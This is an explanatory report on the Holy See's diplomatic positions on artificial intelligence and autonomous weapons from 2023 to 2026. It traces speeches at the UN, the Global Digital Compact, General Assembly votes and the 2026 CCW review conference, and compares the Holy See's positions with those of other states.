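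Petrini was more specific than Caccia about who should write the rules. At the Geneva forum in May, she said the world urgently needed a governance framework for AI, drawn up by experts from different fields. Only governments, however, can conclude a treaty. Her case for international action followed Francis's argument that the good intentions of individual designers are not enough. She wanted AI to respect privacy, due process, democratic principles and freedom of thought and speech, among other things.

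Petrini's New Delhi speech in October was a little more technical. According to the text published by Vatican City State, she said that the criteria and data developers use to train AI models are crucial to whether a system is reliable and respects fundamental rights. She asked for international cooperation on "shared policies" that would guide development by safety standards and ethical principles. The symposium was about technical standards, so a call for a treaty might have seemed out of place. That would not explain the absence of such a call at the Summit of the Future, where heads of state and government had come to discuss global governance.

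### The Summit and the Pact

Parolin told the Summit on 23 September 2024 that governments should rethink what they do in four areas: poverty, disarmament, AI and the needs of future generations. He said there was an urgent need to regulate technology, and that the Holy See "advocates for a regulatory framework for AI ethics" that would cover the whole life cycle of AI and deal with data protection, accountability, bias and the effect on employment, among other subjects (Holy See, 2024).

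This is the clearest list of civilian subjects in the eight statements, and it is close to the concerns in Francis's message. But the request itself was much weaker than his. "Framework" can mean anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines, and "for AI ethics" suggests guidelines. A government could fairly have answered that such a framework already existed, because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation covers the ethics of AI across its life cycle and has provisions on all four subjects.

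Parolin then turned to the documents that the Summit had adopted. He said that the Holy See was "taking note" of the Pact for the Future and its annexes, which include the Global Digital Compact. In UN usage that phrase acknowledges a text without approving or rejecting it. He also entered reservations, which are formal statements that a delegation does not accept a term, or accepts it only in a stated sense. There were two:

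- The Holy See understands "sexual and reproductive health" and "reproductive rights" as part of a holistic concept of health, and does not consider abortion, or access to it, a dimension of these terms.
- It understands "gender" as grounded in a person's biological sexual identity, male or female.

Neither reservation concerns AI, so the Holy See raised no formal objection to what the Compact says about AI, though it did not endorse those passages that day either. It had no vote on the Pact, which is not binding. The reservations were probably meant to stop others from later citing the Pact as evidence that the Holy See had accepted a broader meaning of these terms.

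### A binding framework, five days later

Parolin's call in the General Assembly on 28 September, for states to negotiate a binding framework on both military and non-military uses, was much stronger. A binding framework that states negotiate is a treaty in all but name, so this is the closest that any of the eight statements comes to what Francis had asked for. Even so, the text from the Holy See Mission does not cite the December message. For AI its footnotes refer to the G7 address, in which Francis had not mentioned a treaty. (One footnote also gives the date of the Summit speech as 24 September, although the published text of that speech is dated the 23rd.)

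Parolin did not explain why he asked for more than he had five days earlier. It may be partly because his Summit speech was short and had to spend some time on the Pact, while the general debate let him speak for far longer and choose his own subjects.

The context of the request is a better clue to why Parolin made it. He began with human dignity, worrying that people were losing their understanding of what it means to be human and that machines working on algorithms were sometimes taking a person's place. He then quoted Francis on autonomous weapons and called for all states to reflect on emerging technologies, "particularly within the military domain". In the next sentence he asked for the binding framework, and after that for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. The Holy See had been asking for binding rules on weapons for years, and Parolin seems to have extended that request to civilian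 AI while he was on the subject. If so, he was campaigning for Francis's treaty less deliberately than the sentence suggests on its own.

### From taking note to praise

The Holy See soon became warmer about the Compact. On 21–22 October 2024, the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which advises the UN's Economic and Social Council, held a panel in Geneva. Balestrero (2024), in *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to WSIS outcomes*, called the Compact's adoption "a significant milestone in fostering international cooperation", whereas Parolin had only taken note of it a month before.

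Balestrero wanted the commission's work on AI to draw on two things the Compact provided for: an independent scientific panel on AI and a policy dialogue among governments. He suggested that the commission help produce guidelines for ethical AI, train people in developing countries and give governments a place to compare what works. He said these efforts could help complete an ethical framework, which would underpin "an international instrument". No other speaker had described a route from existing UN work to international rules. Balestrero gave no timetable for it, and the commission can only advise.

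Francis had asked for a binding international treaty to regulate "the development and use of artificial intelligence in its many forms". Balestrero repeated the quoted words almost exactly but replaced "binding international treaty" with "international instrument", which can mean a treaty or a non-binding declaration. His footnote cited the section of Francis's message that asked for a treaty, but the speech itself did not mention that request. Balestrero knew the stronger term, since he had asked the expert group for a "solid legally binding instrument" on weapons that August. He may have thought the milder wording more suitable for an advisory commission, or more likely to win support, but he did not give a reason.

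The rest of his speech was about access. He said developing countries needed rules for governing data and help building computing capacity, and people in rural areas and the poorest countries needed affordable connections. Governments could provide most of this without a treaty.

Six months later, in *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (9 April 2025), Balestrero (2025) stressed the urgency of governing AI but did not mention an international instrument. He raised an issue absent from the earlier statements, the concentration of power over mainstream AI applications in a few companies, citing *Antiqua et Nova*, the note on AI that two Vatican departments had published in January. He also listed harms to workers, education, privacy and human relationships, and warned against the belief that technology can solve every problem.

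His remedy was "ethical regulatory frameworks" that hold all legal entities accountable for their use of AI and "all its consequences". Taken literally, this would make companies answerable even for effects they had not foreseen. But the plural "frameworks" leaves room for each country to write its own, and a large company can often choose where to operate. National rules would do less to limit concentrated power than the treaty Francis had asked for, if that treaty could be enforced.

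Balestrero described the drafting of the scientific panel's terms of reference as "a first step in the right direction" towards a balanced and risk-based approach, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. He did not mention the proposed AI agency in either speech, although Petrini had promoted it in New Delhi a week before the first. The panel assesses evidence and is not a substitute for the agency, which would write norms. The Holy See has continued to support the panel since Francis's death. In June 2026 the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, briefed delegates in New York, and the Holy See (2026) welcomed the panel's mission to assess the risks and effects of AI.

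### The Security Council

The Holy See had little part in the Security Council's discussions of AI under Francis. At the first formal meeting on the subject, on 18 July 2023, only the Council's members, Guterres and two invited experts spoke. The United Nations' account of the 19 December 2024 briefing, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, does not list the Holy See among the speakers either.

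Gallagher spoke on 25 September 2025, five months after Francis's death, at an open debate that South Korea convened and that states outside the Security Council could join. Most of his speech was about military AI. The Holy See (2025) repeated its requests for a moratorium and a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and warned that using AI in nuclear command and control could lead to miscalculation. For emerging technologies in general, Gallagher asked only for a "human-centered approach".

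## How did its positions compare with other states', and what came of them?

### Allies and opponents on weapons

Like many states, the Holy See wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, but it asks for stricter rules than most of them do. By August 2026 over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The draft takes a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. The Holy See accepts that structure but also wants a moratorium while states negotiate.

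In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on behalf of 42 parties to the CCW. They wrote that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that states could settle any remaining differences later, but they did not ask for a moratorium. The Holy See is not among the 42, and its UN observer status does not explain this, because Palestine is also an observer and signed. The Holy See had been asking for negotiations for years, so it probably did not oppose the paper's main request. It may have found the draft too weak or preferred to submit its own papers, as it did in 2016 and 2021.

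The United States has preferred voluntary measures. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a list of good practices that governments can endorse without legal obligation. Russia says existing international humanitarian law is enough, and India has called a binding instrument premature.

China says it supports a ban but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it proposed prohibiting weapons that have all of several features, including that nobody can switch them off once they have started. Almost any army could therefore comply by adding an off switch. The Holy See's mission had also asked for an off switch in 2016, but only as one of three conditions for human control.

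The Associated Press reported in 2023 that some governments had the more practical worry that a treaty would restrict them while their enemies, or armed groups, went on developing the weapons.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. The Holy See could not vote on any of them.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China | India |
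|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Dec 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2 Dec 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 1 Dec 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For, or did not vote |

The figures for the first vote come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). For the third vote, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists only the states that voted against or abstained, and India is not among them.

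States could vote in favour without supporting a treaty, so the large majorities overstate support for what the Holy See wanted. In 2023 the Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the United States could support that without accepting any binding rule. In 2025 the Assembly went a little further and called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

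The United States also changed sides in 2025 on the related subject of military AI, voting against a resolution after supporting a similar one the year before (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Its delegation objected that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. It may have opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons for the same reason, though it gave this explanation for the military AI resolution.

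Some smaller shifts probably had more to do with the war in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted for the 2023 resolution, then abstained a year later, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the other five are close to Russia. Because Russia had voted against both resolutions, they had good reason to fear rules that would bind them but not Russia. In 2025, Poland was the only one of the six to abstain.

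The Holy See's allies on autonomous weapons did not always agree with it on other military uses of AI. In September 2025, Gallagher warned the Security Council against putting AI into nuclear command and control. That December, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of those systems. France had just declared itself ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons in the 42-party joint paper, but it voted against this resolution, as did the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia.

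### Civilian AI and the Global Digital Compact

The Holy See had less support for binding rules on AI in general. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on the subject in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. Neither is binding, and both leave out military uses. They fell far short of the binding treaty on AI "in its many forms" that Francis had asked for, though they included his diplomats' concern for poorer countries.

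Some governments were willing to accept binding rules outside the UN. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Holy See took part in the negotiations as an observer. The treaty exempts national defence and leaves states considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

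The most detailed comparison of positions comes from the talks on the Global Digital Compact. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) sets out what each delegation asked for at one round. The G77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, spoke jointly with China. They wanted all countries to take part equally in governing AI, the UN to have a leading role, and richer countries to transfer technology and knowledge. The United States insisted that any such sharing be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. Russia disputed that supranational bodies were urgently needed to regulate AI.

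The European Union had passed its own binding AI Act, but it did not want a strong UN authority. In the *EU Statement* (2024), delivered that July, its ambassador said that technology needed legal guardrails compatible with international law, but that the EU could not support centralised structures that marginalised companies, academics and civil society. He saw no added value in a proposed AI fund, which he thought would take scarce money from existing programmes, but was open to discussing a scientific panel.

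The Holy See's requests on access were closest to those of developing countries. Affordable connections for everyone were uncontroversial, since the United States and the Baltic states wanted them too, but states differed more over computing capacity and knowledge. Balestrero was on the G77's side in October 2024 when he asked for help with both data governance and computing capacity in developing countries. The AI organisation that Putzer and Gallagher had supported, with its "fullest possible exchange" of information, also fits the G77's wish for shared technology better than the American insistence on voluntary terms.

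Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic came closer to Francis's reasons for a treaty that day than the Holy See did. They said no multilateral framework existed for deciding whether and how to develop advanced technologies, or how to distribute the benefits. Digital Watch records nothing comparable from the Holy See, but lists it with more than a dozen other delegations that wanted to build on existing institutions, avoid creating new ones or improve coordination. If the Holy See's delegate meant that no new institutions were needed, he was contradicting its own proposal for an AI organisation.

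In the final Compact, governments agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and to begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments, companies and civil society. They created no regulator and accepted no binding obligations. They asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing of capacity-building, but did not create a fund. The G77 and China got a UN forum in which every country could take part, and the EU avoided a central authority. The Holy See did not get the binding instrument or the new organisation it had sought.

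The Holy See was also the only delegation in February to request a separate section on protecting children. The final Compact has no such section, although governments committed to prioritise national policies on child safety online.

In August 2025 the General Assembly settled the terms of the Compact's two AI bodies, an expert panel and the Global Dialogue. The panel has 40 members and does not prescribe policy. Governments held the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. Balestrero had hoped that such work would lead towards "an international instrument", but neither body has a mandate to negotiate one.

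### The same requests under a new pope

The Holy See's diplomats continued their work after Francis died on 21 April 2025. On 6 May, two days before the cardinals elected Leo XIV, the Holy See (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that the international community had an important responsibility to regulate AI "in its many forms". The delegate took the quoted phrase from Francis but, like most speakers before him, did not mention a treaty. He recommended the principles of the Rome Call as a basis for regulation and a guide for the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel.

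The next day Caccia (2025) warned that if basic services came to depend on AI, they might favour people who could already afford advanced, personalised tools. In health this could reinforce a "medicine for the rich". He also worried that using AI as the standard way to solve problems would discourage people from helping one another. He too wanted the Dialogue and the panel to set common ethical limits, which suggests that the Holy See had decided to work through the bodies governments had agreed to create.

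The Holy See renewed its call for a moratorium on AI weapons development in February 2026, when Monsignor Daniel Pacho represented it at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) contrasts the request with a January memo in which US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning".

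Leo XIV then addressed the subject in an encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which he signed in May 2026. The Holy See's diplomats have since cited its appeal to stop the technological arms race. On 30 October, Leo wrote on X that AI "must be 'disarmed'" and urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban on autonomous weapons (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

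The Holy See submitted a working paper to that meeting, the CCW's review conference in November. According to INFOVATICANA's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See again asked for a moratorium and a binding two-tier instrument. It also revived its 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation, which would now supervise the development of autonomous weapons. It had previously described the organisation's purpose as exchanging research, and then as drafting norms. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes an argument that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could escalate out of control very quickly.

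The paper specifies what states should ban more precisely than earlier statements did. According to Catholic Culture, the Holy See wanted to ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets, and any whose expected effects include "accidental human casualties". The first ban is close to what the ICRC (2026) had recommended in August, that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

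The second part goes well beyond existing law, which permits an attack expected to kill some civilians as long as the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. It is also unclear how it would apply to an anti-tank weapon, which targets a vehicle but will probably kill the crew, because it is debatable whether those deaths count as accidental. On a strict reading, little would remain legal except defences against missiles, drones and other unmanned objects.

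### How states missed the 2026 target

The Holy See backed Guterres's recommendation that states conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. By the time the review conference opened on 16 November 2026, states could no longer meet that deadline, and supporters of a treaty hoped only to start negotiations.

In early September, 128 countries agreed on the expert group's text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference launch negotiations.

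The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The reason was the CCW's consensus rule. Supporters of a treaty could not put their proposal to a vote, so they had to keep rewriting it until no country objected. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the changes closely. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives this sequence:

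1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states were willing to finish in one year.
2. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. That night it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
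4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding.
5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase was gone.

The supporters made all these concessions because the expert group's mandate was expiring, and without a decision the CCW might have had no process on autonomous weapons. Russia had already shown it was willing to obstruct the meeting. On the first day it blocked the opening in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, and the parties had to meet informally all week. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as saying that the conference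 never formally adopted its agenda.

UN bodies have used "elaborate" in mandates that produced treaties, so the word leaves room for one here. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The bigger obstacles are that the instrument's legal status is undecided and that its adoption will again require consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block it in 2028. The Holy See could also have blocked the weakened text in November, but let it pass.

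Treaty supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and later for cluster munitions. Rauf told Deen that supporters are increasingly prepared to do so, but that much depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028. Such a treaty would not need the main military powers' permission, though it would probably not bind them, at least at first.

### Influence or agreement?

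There is no good evidence that the Holy See changed any state's position on AI. Many governments agree with it, but most had their own reasons, and some reached the same position first. Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in May 2013, almost three years before Jurkovič asked the CCW for one. The Secretary-General set the 2026 target, and the Holy See endorsed it afterwards. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so if its position and the Holy See's are similar because of influence, the ICRC may well have influenced the Holy See.

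The General Assembly votes also suggest that papal appeals had little effect on governments. Any effect should have been visible in countries with large Catholic populations after Francis spoke to the G7 in June 2024. Poland voted in favour in 2023 but abstained in 2024 and 2025. Argentina, Francis's home country, voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but abstained in 2025. India became less opposed over the same period, but nothing connects that change to the Holy See. The votes are weak evidence, because other pressures on these governments could have hidden a small papal effect, and the resolutions called for much less than the pope did.

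The Holy See probably had more influence on public attention than on votes. The Associated Press report on the November conference named Leo XIV among those urging quick action, and *Newsweek* had covered his appeal three weeks earlier. Few delegations of the Holy See's size could expect such coverage. Publicity can help campaigners press their own governments, but it did not change the result in Geneva, where the decision depended on the few states least inclined to agree.

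In 2007 and 2008, the Holy See was in the core group of seven governments that led the negotiations on cluster munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Four of that group were among the seven governments that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026, but the Holy See was not.
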